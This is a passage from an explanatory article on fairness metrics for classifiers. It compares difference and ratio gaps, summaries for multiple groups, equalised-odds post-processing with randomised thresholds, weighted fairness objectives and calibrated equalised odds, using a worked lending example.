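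Changing the threshold for Black defendants reduces the value to 0.03 but raises their false-negative rate from 40% to 60%. No measure of the gap alone can detect that increase.

### Differences and ratios

All the summaries so far subtract one rate from another, but dividing them can give a very different impression. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that predicts re-offending with an FPR of 0.02 for Black people and 0.01 for white people. The difference is only one percentage point, but among people who would not re-offend, Black people are twice as likely to get a high-risk label.

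Yeh and colleagues define the ratio gap as 1 minus the smaller rate divided by the larger, so that zero means equality, as it does for the difference. A little algebra gives

ratio gap = difference ÷ larger rate

In the example, this is 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5. A rate can't be more than 1, so the ratio gap is never smaller than the difference. A limit of 0.1 on the ratio gap therefore keeps the difference within 0.1 as well, whereas a limit of 0.1 on the difference allows ratio gaps all the way up to 1. (Yeh and colleagues also claim that the difference will then meet any stricter limit. That is a slip, since rates of 1.0 and 0.8 give 0.2 on both measures.)

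How far the two measures diverge depends on the size of the rates. For a difference of 0.05, their formulas give these ranges:

| Both groups' rates are between | Ratio gap is between |
|---|---|
| 0.85 and 0.94 | 0.053 and 0.056 |
| 0.01 and 0.10 | 0.50 and 0.83 |

For common outcomes the choice hardly matters, but for rare errors it matters a great deal.

Yeh and colleagues drew 1.5 million sets of random parameters for a simple classifier and tested the resulting models on two real datasets, COMPAS and a collection of statements by American politicians, some of them lies. The models' accuracy stayed between 0.3 and 0.7, so differences and ratios in accuracy gave similar results. False-positive and false-negative rates ranged from 0 to 1, and the same difference could correspond to very different ratios.

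When the models had no access to race or party, the differences in error rates were much smaller, but the ratio gaps still ranged from 0 to 1. A model that nobody has tried to make fair may therefore stay within a limit on the difference.

They also trained models to be fair by each measure. Adding either the difference or the ratio gap to the training objective as a simple penalty gave almost the same results. The choice mattered more with an algorithm that guarantees, with high confidence, that the gap stays within a limit. On the COMPAS data, models that this algorithm trained to keep the difference in false-negative rates small had widely varying ratio gaps.

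Yeh and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the ratio by default, and report both the ratio and the difference when the application gives them a reason to prefer the difference. They asked five teams why their papers had used the difference, and all five said they had simply followed earlier work.

The ratio also has a weakness, because it depends on whether one compares true-positive or false-negative rates. For the small social-services programme, with TPRs of 2% and 1%, the ratio gap is 0.5 for the true-positive rates but about 0.01 for the false-negative rates. The difference is 0.01 for both.

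The choice of positive class affects Fairlearn's ratio function, which by default returns the smaller of the TPR ratio and the FPR ratio. For the lender, both are 0.75 (0.60 ÷ 0.80 and 0.15 ÷ 0.20). If the lender codes default as the positive class, the FPR ratio becomes 0.20 ÷ 0.40 and the function returns 0.50, although no decision has changed. The average absolute gap, the larger gap and the Euclidean distance stay the same.

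A ratio also doesn't show how many people a disparity affects. FPRs of 0.02 and 0.01 mean ten extra false positives per thousand actual negatives. FPRs of 0.40 and 0.20 have the same ratio but mean 200 extra. The simplest remedy is to publish each group's TPR and FPR next to any summary.

### More than two groups

With more than two groups, there are more gaps to combine. Suppose the lender also has a group C with 300 repayers and 700 defaulters, and approves 225 of the repayers and 210 of the defaulters.

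| | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Group B | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Group C | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| All applicants | 0.745 | 0.215 |
| Largest gap between two groups | 0.20 (A and B) | 0.15 (B and C) |
| Largest gap to the overall rate | 0.145 (B) | 0.085 (C) |
| Average gap over the three pairs | 0.133 | 0.10 |

By default, Fairlearn uses the largest gap between two groups, with the gap to the overall rate as an option. It does this separately for the TPR and the FPR, then returns the larger result, 0.20, or the mean, 0.175. The mean is higher than the average gap for any pair of groups in the table, because the largest TPR gap and the largest FPR gap involve different pairs. The highest average for a single pair is 0.15, between B and C.

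The largest pairwise gap depends only on the two groups with the highest and lowest rates. Group C's TPR could fall from 0.75 to 0.61, denying loans to 42 more repayers, and the largest TPR gap would still be 0.20. A tiny group with an unreliable rate can also determine the result.

A group's gap to the overall rate depends on the sizes of the groups, because a large group pulls the overall rate towards its own. If there were only groups A and B, and A had nine-tenths of the repayers, the overall TPR would be 0.78, 0.02 below group A's. If both groups had the same number of repayers, each group's TPR would be 0.10 from the overall TPR, half the gap between the groups. An auditor can therefore make a disparity look much smaller by switching to this measure.

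Averaging over pairs can hide one badly served group. Suppose nine of ten groups have the same TPR and the tenth has a TPR 0.20 lower. Only 9 of the 45 pairs have a gap, so the average gap is 0.04. Oracle's fairness toolkit also averages by default, but it compares each group with the rest of the population.

Yu and colleagues use a version of the signed average for groups defined by several characteristics at once, such as non-white women. They add each group's TPR and FPR, then take half the difference between the highest and lowest sums. This can detect a disparity that separate checks by sex and race would miss, but a TPR gap can still cancel an FPR gap.

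MATLAB instead compares each group with a reference group, by default the largest. In MathWorks' *Explore Fairness Metrics for Credit Scoring Model*, a model predicts which credit card customers will default, and the reference group is people aged 45 to 59. The average absolute gap from the reference group is 0.51 for customers under 30 and 0.19 for those aged 60 or over. But the model flags the younger group more often than the reference group and the older group less often, so the gap between the younger and older groups is 0.70.

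MATLAB's threshold search goes further and merges everyone outside the reference group into a single group. MathWorks warns that its limits apply only to the merged group, and the credit example shows why that matters:

| Housing | TPR | FPR | Average absolute gap to homeowners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 0.497 | 0.310 | 0 |
| Tenants | 0.611 | 0.397 | 0.101 |
| Other | 0.415 | 0.191 | 0.100 |
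| Tenants and other, merged | 0.564 | 0.336 | 0.046 |

Tenants and people with other housing each differ from homeowners by about 0.10, twice the default limit of 0.05. Their gaps have opposite signs, so merging the two groups brings the gap within the limit.

### The weights inside a summary

Every summary implies a judgement about how much each kind of error matters. The table shows how much each summary would improve if the lender reduced one gap or the other by 0.01 at the middle threshold.

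| Summary | TPR gap falls from 0.20 to 0.19 | FPR gap falls from 0.05 to 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute gap | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Larger gap | 0.010 | 0 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.010 | 0.002 |

If a lender tracks only the larger gap, reducing the FPR gap doesn't change the reported number while the TPR gap is larger. The average gives the two rates equal weight, so it can weight people unequally. Group B has four times as many defaulters as repayers, so one percentage point of the FPR is 8 defaulters, while one percentage point of the TPR is 2 repayers. Each repayer therefore counts four times as much as each defaulter. A lender that wants a different balance has to choose the weights itself.

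## How can a trained model's error rates be made exactly equal?

A lender that insists on closing both gaps completely must choose which true-positive and false-positive rates the groups will share, because approving everyone and refusing everyone would both satisfy equalised odds. It doesn't have to decide how much each gap matters, since both will be zero. Hardt and colleagues gave a method for finding the best pair of rates. It changes only the decisions and leaves the trained model as it is, which is called post-processing. The lender needs past records of scores, groups and outcomes to work out the new decision rule, but only each applicant's score and group to apply it. Penn and Patty note that the method has become a standard tool.

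### Starting from yes-or-no decisions

Suppose the lender has thrown away the scores and knows only who passed the shared middle threshold. It can now only keep or reverse each decision, and it can do this at random. A rule then consists of four approval probabilities: a₁ for group A applicants who passed, a₀ for group A applicants who failed, and b₁ and b₀ for the same two sets in group B. In group A, 20% of defaulters passed and 80% failed, so the new FPR is 0.20a₁ + 0.80a₀. The other rates follow in the same way.

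| | New FPR | New TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.20a₁ + 0.80a₀ | 0.80a₁ + 0.20a₀ |
| Group B | 0.15b₁ + 0.85b₀ | 0.60b₁ + 0.40b₀ |

The two FPRs have to be equal, and so do the two TPRs. Among the rules that achieve this, the lender wants the one with the fewest mistakes. The groups together contain 700 repayers and 1,300 defaulters, so the expected number of mistakes is

700 × (1 − TPR) + 1,300 × FPR

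Every expression here is a sum of unknowns multiplied by known numbers, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. The solution is a₁ = 0.75, b₁ = 1 and a₀ = b₀ = 0. This is the adjustment described earlier, in which the lender leaves group B's decisions alone and refuses a random quarter of the group A applicants who passed. Both groups end up at (0.15, 0.60), and the lender makes 475 mistakes among 2,000 applicants, or 23.75%.

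The ROC plot shows the same solution. For each group, the points the lender can reach fill a four-sided figure. Its corners are the group's original decisions, those decisions reversed, refusing everyone at (0, 0) and approving everyone at (1, 1). The lender reaches every other point by choosing randomly between corners. Both groups must end up at the same point, so it must lie where the two figures overlap. Group B's original point, (0.15, 0.60), lies on the edge of group A's figure, three-quarters of the way from (0, 0) to (0.20, 0.80), so the lender keeps three-quarters of group A's approvals.

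Tang and Zhang (2022) prove in *Attainability and Optimality* that the overlap always contains a useful rule if the original decisions are better than chance in every group. Each figure then contains a triangle formed by the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and a point above it, and triangles on the same side of a shared base must overlap.

### Starting from a score

A lender that still has the scores has more options if it may use a different threshold for each group. It can also mix two thresholds within a group by approving everyone above the higher one, refusing everyone below the lower one, and approving those in between with some fixed probability. By varying that probability, the lender can reach any point on the straight line between the two thresholds' points on the ROC plot. It can therefore reach the whole area between the diagonal and the convex hull of the group's ROC curve, which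 is the shape of a string stretched tightly over the curve.

As before, the lender looks for the best point in the overlap. At each FPR, the upper edge of the overlap follows whichever group's hull is lower. In the example, that is group A's hull up to an FPR of 0.075 and group B's after that. The cost changes at a constant rate along each straight edge, so at least one corner is always optimal.

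| Corner of the overlap (FPR, TPR) | How it arises | Cost if both mistakes cost 1 | Cost if a bad loan costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Refuse everyone | 700 | 700 |
| (0.075, 0.45) | The hulls cross | 482.5 | 580 |
| (0.15, 0.60) | Group B's middle threshold | 475 | 670 |
| (0.40, 0.80) | Group B's low threshold | 660 | 1,180 |
| (1, 1) | Approve everyone | 1,300 | 2,600 |

If both mistakes are equally bad, the scores don't help, and the lender ends up with the same rule as before. If lending to a defaulter is twice as bad as refusing a repayer, the best point is (0.075, 0.45). The lender reaches it in group A by approving a random three-quarters of applicants above the high threshold. In group B, it approves everyone above the high threshold and a random quarter of those between the middle and high thresholds. A lender with only the middle-threshold decisions couldn't reach that point,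 and its lowest cost would be 670.

If a bad loan costs more than about 3.2 times as much as a missed repayer, the best equalised-odds rule is to refuse everyone. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) allows for the case where the optimal classifier gives everyone the same answer. Without the fairness constraint, a lender that considers a bad loan as costly as four missed repayers would still lend to group A applicants above the high threshold. Equalised odds would deny loans to 300 repayers in group A without helping anyone in group B, whom the lender would refuse either way.

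### Why equal opportunity needs no lottery

Equal opportunity is easier to achieve. If each group's ROC curve is continuous, it passes through every TPR from 0 to 1, so the lender can pick a target TPR and read off the threshold that produces it in each group. The lender then only has to find the target with the lowest loss. Hardt and colleagues show that the loss has no separate local minima as the target changes, so a simple search works: compare two targets, discard the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeat.

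Equalised odds requires equal false-positive rates as well as equal true-positive rates, so fixed thresholds work only where the two groups' ROC curves meet. Choosing between thresholds at random removes this restriction because it can also achieve the rates at points under the curves.

In the example, the best rule for equal opportunity uses the high threshold in group A and the middle threshold in group B, which gives both groups a TPR of 0.60.

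| Rule | Group A (FPR, TPR) | Group B (FPR, TPR) | Repayers refused | Defaulters approved | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest mistakes: A middle, B high | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.05, 0.40) | 220 | 140 | 18% |
| Shared middle threshold | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.15, 0.60) | 180 | 220 | 20% |
| Equal opportunity: A high, B middle | (0.10, 0.60) | (0.15, 0.60) | 280 | 170 | 22.5% |
| Equalised odds | (0.15, 0.60) | (0.15, 0.60) | 280 | 195 | 23.75% |

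Within each group, the lender approves as many repayers under equalised odds as under equal opportunity. The only difference is that under equalised odds it approves 75 defaulters in group A instead of 50. It makes those 25 extra bad loans only to match group B's false-positive rate.

Fixed thresholds work here because each group has one that gives a TPR of exactly 0.60. A score that takes only a few values often has no such match, and a lottery can then help even with a single condition. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, give an example with demographic parity. Everyone in one group has identical features, and three-quarters of them are positive. The other group splits into two equal halves, one with 50% positives and one with none. A fixed rule must accept all of the first group or none of it, so it can equalise acceptance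 rates only by accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, and both options are wrong half the time. Accepting a random half of the first group and the half of the second that contains positives is wrong 37.5% of the time. Agarwal and Deshpande also prove that, for a single condition such as equal opportunity, the most accurate rule needs a lottery at no more than one score in each group.

### How good the adjusted decisions are

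Hardt and colleagues prove that training a new model with fairness in mind is no better than adjusting an existing one if the existing model's score is Bayes-optimal. A Bayes-optimal score is the true probability of repayment, given the applicant's group and everything else in the application.

The proof starts with any rule that satisfies equalised odds, however it uses the application, and builds a simpler one. For each applicant, the lender picks a random person from the same group with the same ideal score and copies the decision the original rule would give that person. This leaves each group's error rates unchanged because, among people with the same group and ideal score, nothing else in the application helps to predict who will repay. The new rule uses only the score and the group, so post-processing could have produced it.

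A real score is an estimate of the ideal one. To measure its error, Hardt and colleagues compare the share of people above each threshold under the two scores, separately for repayers and defaulters in each group. Let d be the largest difference. If no mistake has a loss above 1, post-processing the real score gives an average loss per person at most 2√2 × d higher than that of the best possible equalised-odds rule. For d = 0.02, that is up to 5.7 extra mistakes per 100 people. For d = 0.10, it is up to 28, which is more than the lender's whole error rate. The bound is therefore informative only for a score that is already very good. Even then, the best equalised-odds rule may be much worse than the original decisions, so Hardt and colleagues recommend looking for better features and more data first.

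The optimality result doesn't apply if a lender has kept only yes-or-no decisions. Tang and Zhang show that adjusting such decisions never does better than training a model on all the features with equalised odds as a constraint, and may do worse. The two results are consistent because turning a score into a yes-or-no decision discards information.

### Profit in the credit-score study

In Hardt and colleagues' credit-score study, equalised odds cost the lender about a fifth of its maximum profit, against 7% for equal opportunity. The difference arose because the scores predicted default more accurately for white borrowers than for Asian, Hispanic or Black borrowers. Under equal opportunity, the lender can still use that extra accuracy to avoid bad loans to white borrowers. Under equalised odds it can't, because all four groups must have the same true-positive and false-positive rates, at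 a point below every group's ROC curve. Matching these rates took two thresholds per group, with a lottery for borrowers who scored between them. Hardt and colleagues chose the thresholds that put the fewest people in the lottery.

A single race-blind threshold cost the lender almost nothing, but Black borrowers who wouldn't default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Demographic parity cost the lender the most and reversed that disparity.

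The size of these losses depends on the study's definition of default, which was falling at least 90 days behind on any account within the next 18 to 24 months. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for the best loan rates, the default rate by this measure is 18%, but only about 2% of new loans go bad. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure partly because it makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalised odds easier to see. The percentages are better evidence of how the four rules rank than of how much a real lender would lose.

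### The objection to lotteries

In the running example, the lender refuses about 125 group A applicants at random, about 100 of whom would have repaid, so two applicants with identical records can get different answers. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* makes this objection in detail, using the same credit data on a rescaled score. Under the lottery, a white applicant with a score of 25 has the same 50% chance of a loan as one with a score of 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as one with a score of 25. Some Black applicants have a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant gets.

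The study proposes replacing the flat lottery with a curve along which the chance of approval rises from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one, while the average chance across the interval stays the same. In tests on the credit data and on COMPAS, four types of curve changed each group's accuracy by less than 0.03 percentage points and kept the error gaps below 0.0003. The white applicant with a score of 49.5 became 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with a score of 25.

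The lender could grade its lottery in group A in a similar way.

| Group A applicants | Number | Share who repay | Chance of a loan, flat lottery | Chance of a loan, graded lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the high threshold | 350 | 86% | 75% | 84% |
| Between high and middle | 150 | 67% | 75% | 42% |
| Between middle and low | 225 | 33% | 0% | 8% |
| Below the low threshold | 275 | 9% | 0% | 0% |

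Both lotteries produce an FPR of 0.15 and a TPR of 0.60. The graded one favours safer applicants, which seems fairer, but it puts 725 people in the lottery instead of 500.

Smoothing also doesn't remove every jump. The group with the lowest ROC curve at the chosen point keeps a single fixed threshold, as Hispanic borrowers do in the credit data and African-American men do in the COMPAS data. Its members still face an abrupt cut-off, without the intermediate chances that other groups get. The smoothed curves can also be steep. On one of them, a Black applicant's chance of a loan rises at a rate of 42 percentage points per point of score at the steepest point.

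Another response is to choose more carefully whose decisions to change. Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Bias Mitigation Post-Processing for Individual and Group Fairness*, point out that group criteria depend only on averages, so they don't determine which individuals' decisions should change. Their method looks for people in the disadvantaged group who would probably get a different decision if they belonged to the other group, and gives them that decision. However, it aims for similar approval rates and doesn't guarantee equalised odds.

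### Drawing lots only once

Lotteries also have a practical weakness because, as Tang and Zhang note, an applicant who loses could ask the bank to run the model again. In group A, a second try would raise the chance of approval from 75% to 94%. If everyone kept trying, the group would return to (0.20, 0.80) and both gaps would reopen.

The lender can prevent this by fixing each person's draw in advance. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019) studies how closely a fixed rule can imitate a random one. One of its constructions uses a hash function, which turns an applicant's details into a number that looks random but is the same every time those details are entered. The lender approves the applicant if the number is low enough. About three-quarters of the group A applicants who passed would still get loans, and applying again with the same details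 would not change the decision.

But two nearly identical applicants can get completely different numbers. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) prove in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that, in the worst case, hashing treats similar people almost as inconsistently as tossing a separate coin for each of them. Drawing one number for everybody avoids this, but it makes the error rates unreliable. All 500 group A applicants who passed have the same 75% chance, so a single draw would approve all of them or none. The group's rates would be (0.20, 0.80) or (0, 0), never (0.15, 0.60).

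Wu and colleagues propose a compromise, a hash function that usually gives similar applicants the same number, so most pairs of similar applicants get the same decision. The overall rates stay close to their targets with high probability. But someone first has to define which applicants count as similar, and that may be as contentious as the lottery.

An ordinary lottery equalises the rates only on average. With 400 repayers in the draw, group A's true-positive rate would typically differ from 0.60 by one or two percentage points.

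### When fixed rules are enough

Tang and Zhang find that a fixed rule can satisfy equalised odds only if the data meet a demanding condition. They illustrate this with a model whose only inputs are a person's group and one yes-or-no feature.

| Share of people with the feature | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, negatives | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Group 0, positives | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Group 1, negatives | 0.7 | 0.7 |
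| Group 1, positives | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the first example, the model can accept people with the feature in group 0 and people without it in group 1. Both groups then have an FPR of 0.3 and a TPR of 0.8. In the second, the same rule gives group 0 an FPR of 0.4 and a TPR of 0.6, and group 1 an FPR of 0.3 and a TPR of 0.8. The only fixed rules that equalise the rates there are accepting everyone and rejecting everyone. When Tang and Zhang simulated 500 people from the second example, a method that uses randomisation reduced the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps to 0.03, while a deterministic method left it at 0.34. The two methods were almost equally accurate, at 54% and 55%. They also differ in other ways, so randomisation may not explain the whole difference in the gap.

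If the model outputs a score, the lender can sometimes equalise the error rates without a lottery by giving each group its own threshold. If the groups' ROC curves have the same shape, these thresholds can put every group at any chosen point on the shared curve. If the curves only cross, the thresholds can put the groups at the crossing point, though more than two curves are unlikely to all cross at the same point. If the lender's score were finer and its ROC curves followed the straight lines between the known points, it could put both groups at (0.075, 0.45) without a lottery. Its total error would then be 24.1% instead of 23.75%, which seems a small increase to accept in exchange for not refusing people at random.

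*Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) links the advantage of randomised rules to ties, so much depends on how many people share exactly the same score. Without ties, the lender could imitate a lottery by using, for example, the last digits of the score, but this would be just as arbitrary as a real one.

A lender may not need exact equality. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) describes, in terms of thresholds, the most accurate classifier whose larger gap stays within a set limit. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) notes that making a rule deterministic may reduce accuracy or slightly violate the constraint, but its own randomised rule is already nearly deterministic. In the running example, the equal-opportunity thresholds leave an FPR gap of 0.05. If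 the lender can accept that gap, it needs no lottery and makes 25 fewer mistakes.

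## How much should each gap count in a combined objective?

A lender that will accept small gaps still has to decide which gap matters more, and how many extra mistakes it would make to close one. A combined objective puts both judgements into one formula, and the lender picks the rule that makes it smallest:

objective = error + L × [w × |TPR gap| + (1 − w) × |FPR gap|]

The error is the share of all applicants about whom the lender is wrong. L sets how much fairness counts against error. At L = 0 only mistakes matter, and as L grows the lender makes more mistakes to narrow the gaps. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the TPR gap counts relative to the FPR gap. At w = 1 only the TPR gap counts, as under equal opportunity, and at w = 0 only the FPR gap counts, as under predictive equality. With L = 1 and w = 0.5, the lender would accept up to 5 percentage points more error, or 100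 more mistakes among the 2,000 applicants, to cut the TPR gap by 0.10.

*Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification* (Bechavod and Ligett, 2017) uses the same objective with a separate weight on each gap. Those weights correspond to L × w and L × (1 − w), and the user sets them in advance. The paper's experiments cover only three combinations: the FPR gap alone, the TPR gap alone, and both equally.

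### What the weights do in the example

Suppose the lender can use a different threshold for each group and can choose between thresholds at random. The table gives the objective at L = 1 for four rules that all keep group B at its middle threshold, (0.15, 0.60). The lowest value in each column is in bold.

| Group A's threshold | TPR gap | FPR gap | Error | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
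| Middle | 0.20 | 0.05 | 20% | 0.265 | 0.325 | 0.385 |
| Even mix of high and middle | 0.10 | 0 | 21.25% | **0.2225** | 0.2625 | 0.3025 |
| High | 0 | 0.05 | 22.5% | 0.270 | 0.250 | **0.230** |
| Lottery for exact equality | 0 | 0 | 23.75% | 0.2375 | **0.2375** | 0.2375 |

At w = 0.1, the lender approves everyone in group A above the high threshold and a random half of those between the high and middle thresholds. This gives group A an FPR of 0.15 and a TPR of 0.70, which closes the FPR gap but leaves a TPR gap of 0.10. To close the TPR gap too, the lender would have to refuse another 50 repayers in group A, which would raise the error by 0.025 and lower the penalty by only 0.01.

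At w = 0.9 the best rule is the earlier one for equal opportunity. Approving 25 more bad loans would also close the FPR gap, but it would add 0.0125 to the error and reduce the gap penalty by only 0.005. At w = 0.5 both of the last steps lower the objective, so the best rule is the one that makes both rates exactly equal across groups.

The turning points depend on the size of group A. Its 500 repayers are a quarter of all applicants, so raising its TPR by 0.01 reduces the error by 0.0025. Starting from exact equality, that change also opens a TPR gap of 0.01, which adds L × w × 0.01 to the penalty, so the lender gains by breaking equality if L × w is below 0.25. Group A also has 500 defaulters, so the same reasoning applies to its FPR and L × (1 − w). When both products are at least 0.25, exact equality minimises the objective.

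At L = 1, exact equality is optimal for any w from 0.25 to 0.75, so two managers who prefer 0.3 and 0.7 would choose the same rule. If L is below 0.5, no value of w makes exact equality the unique best rule, because the two products, Lw and L(1 − w), add up to L and so cannot both reach 0.25.

Raising L with w fixed at 0.5 gives a series of jumps:

| L | Best rule | TPR gap | FPR gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
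| Below 0.13 | A middle, B high | 0.40 | 0.15 | 18% |
| 0.13 to 0.17 | Both middle | 0.20 | 0.05 | 20% |
| 0.17 to 0.50 | A mixed, B middle | 0.10 | 0 | 21.25% |
| Above 0.50 | Exact equality | 0 | 0 | 23.75% |

A small change in L can therefore alter many decisions or none. Whoever sets the weights should examine the resulting decision rules before choosing final values.

### Equal weights, head counts or harm?

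Equal weights are the usual default, mostly because they are simple, but like the average gap they can count some people more than others.

Weighting the gaps by the number of people they affect avoids that. At the shared middle threshold, the TPR gap is four times the FPR gap, but each amounts to 40 people in group B. If group B had group A's rates, 40 more of its repayers (0.20 × 200) and 40 more of its defaulters (0.05 × 800) would get loans. To count each person equally, the lender would set w to 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2. At L = 1, it would then close the FPR gap and leave half of the TPR gap.

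Weighting by head count gives a different w depending on which applicants the lender counts. All applicants together include 700 repayers and 1,300 defaulters, which gives w = 0.35, while group A alone gives 0.5. Either value leads to exact equality. Head counts also work badly for rare conditions. If 1% of patients have a cancer, w would be 0.01, and a screening programme would almost ignore differences between groups in how many cancers it misses. A low weight has some statistical justification there, because a rate based on few people is unreliable. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which penalises the two gaps separately, notes that positive cases are typically the scarcer ones in small subgroups.

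It is better to choose w according to the harm each kind of error does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false-negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false-positive rates for detention. That means a w near 1 for the screening test and, if detention is the positive decision, near 0 for the court. For credit, *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) considers it worse to refuse a deserving borrower than to lend to someone who can't repay. It therefore gives the two mistakes different costs in the error term, and separately limits the gap in false-negative rates. Setting those costs is a different decision from setting w, because the costs concern how much harm the lender does in total, while w concerns how that harm is spread between groups.

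Harm and head counts can be combined. If refusing a repayer is k times as bad as approving a defaulter, counting group B's members gives

w = 200k ÷ (200k + 800)

Equal weights are then right only if k = 4. But at L = 1, any k between about 1.3 and 12 leads to exact equality, so a rough estimate of harm would be enough.

Sometimes even a rough estimate may be impossible. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, associate equalised odds with cases such as risky surgery, where both errors cause harms that "cannot be directly compared". They also point out that the same error can do different harm in different uses. If police use face recognition to find wanted people in a crowd, a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. If a government uses it to check that someone is complying with visa conditions, a missed match could lead to deportation. A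 weight chosen for one use therefore shouldn't be applied to another without a new justification.

### Asking people for the weights

Few people could say what L should be if asked directly. Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, propose a question that a policy-maker could answer about two systems. The first system wrongly labels as high-risk 40% of harmless defendants in one group and 20% in another. The second has the same false-positive rate in both groups. How high would that rate have to be before the policy-maker preferred the first system?

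An answer of 35% means the policy-maker would accept a 5-point rise in the overall rate, from 30% to 35%, to remove a 20-point gap. An answer below 30% would be inconsistent with caring about either errors or gaps, so Menghani and colleagues would warn the person and let them answer again. They also suggest asking several versions of the question and fitting a line through the answers. They offer this as an example of how to find out how much a gap matters to someone, not as a tested procedure.

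The lender can use the same answers to set both weights in its objective. Defaulters are 65% of applicants, so a 5-point rise in the FPR adds 3.25 points of error. If the manager would accept that to remove a 20-point FPR gap, L × (1 − w) is 0.0325 ÷ 0.20, or about 0.16. Suppose the manager would also accept a 10-point fall in the TPR to remove a 20-point TPR gap. Repayers are 35% of applicants, so that fall adds 3.5 points of error, and L × w is 0.035 ÷ 0.20 = 0.175. These give L ≈ 0.34 and w ≈ 0.52, and the best rule is then the even mix in group A, with an error of 21.25%.

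Menghani and colleagues penalise only the part of the false-positive gap that exceeds some multiple of the difference in the groups' average risk. The policy-maker's answers determine the multiple. If one group's members all have a 51% chance of re-offending and the other's all have a 49% chance, a threshold of 50% gives false-positive rates of 100% and 0%. With the answer above, and with the two kinds of error treated as equally bad, the multiple is 2, so the 2-point difference in risk would justify a gap of only 4 points.

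*Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo, 2020) describes a way to infer the weights from an expert's comparisons instead of asking for numbers, because people are often poor at stating absolute preferences. The expert sees the error rates of two classifiers and says which is better. Each answer narrows the range of possible weights, as in a binary search. The procedure first finds how much each type of error counts, then the weights on the gaps, and finally the balance between accuracy and fairness. For example, the lender could ask a manager to choose between the rules that were best at w = 0.1 and w = 0.9. If L is 1, choosing the first rule implies that w is below about 0.42.

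The method tolerates some inconsistent answers, but it assumes that the expert's preferences fit a formula of this kind. Recent surveys suggest that one set of weights may not suit everyone. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States about automated decisions in hiring, prison sentencing, mortgages and medical insurance. To test the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, they offered options ranging from a system that strongly favours brunettes but is otherwise correct to one that favours nobody but is highly inaccurate. Preferences depended heavily on the setting, and many participants regarded unfair results as a kind of inaccuracy. It is therefore hard to infer a value of L from their choices, because the formula treats unfairness and inaccuracy as separate.

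Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess a credit model. The participants chose different fairness measures for different personal characteristics and set stricter limits than experts usually do, and some preferred to design their own measures. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) surveyed 837 people about job matching. Most fell into clusters that favoured performance measures such as precision, while smaller clusters favoured fairness measures. Averaging everyone's answers would give the larger clusters the most influence, whether or not the errors affect their members.

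### Equalising one weighted cost

Pleiss and colleagues study a condition that is easy to confuse with the combined objective. It gives each group a single cost, a × FPR + b × FNR, and requires the two groups' costs to be equal. A group's low false-negative rate can then offset its high false-positive rate.

Suppose the lender weights both errors equally and uses the low threshold in group A and the middle threshold in group B:

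| | FPR | FNR | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, low threshold | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Group B, middle threshold | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The costs are equal, yet the gaps in true-positive rate and false-positive rate are both 0.35. The combined objective would count both gaps because it uses absolute values.

Pleiss and colleagues chose a single cost because they wanted to keep scores calibrated. They measure errors by average scores, without a threshold. The FPR is the average score of the negatives, and the FNR is 1 minus the average score of the positives. When scores are calibrated, one of these rates determines the other through the earlier formula, so equalising a second cost would require equal base rates or perfect prediction.

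The method raises the error in the better-served group by replacing the scores of a random part of that group with the group's base rate. Suppose the lender's calibrated score averages 0.70 for repayers in group A and 0.55 for repayers in group B, so the false-negative rates are 0.30 and 0.45. To equalise them, the lender gives a random 75% of group A a score of 0.50, which is that group's base rate.

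| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNR | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.1125 |

The false-negative gap closes, but the false-positive gap grows from 0.19 to 0.34, and nobody in group B is better off. If group B's false-negative rate were 0.60, the method could not close the false-negative gap, because giving everyone in group A a score of 0.50 raises group A's rate only to 0.50. Pleiss and colleagues had this problem with COMPAS and could not equalise the false-positive rates while keeping the scores calibrated.

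A weighted cost worked better on heart disease data comparing middle-aged adults with seniors. It counted a false negative three times as much as a false positive, because delayed treatment is worse than an unnecessary check-up. The two groups' costs were already almost equal, so the method changed little, but the groups still experienced different types of errors.

AIF360 calls this method "calibrated equalised odds" and lets users equalise the false-negative rate, the false-positive rate or a "weighted" combination. The name is misleading because none of the options requires both rates to be equal. On US census income data, the false-negative option reduced the false-negative gap between women and men from 0.10 to 0.02 but widened the false-positive gap from 0.12 to 0.21.

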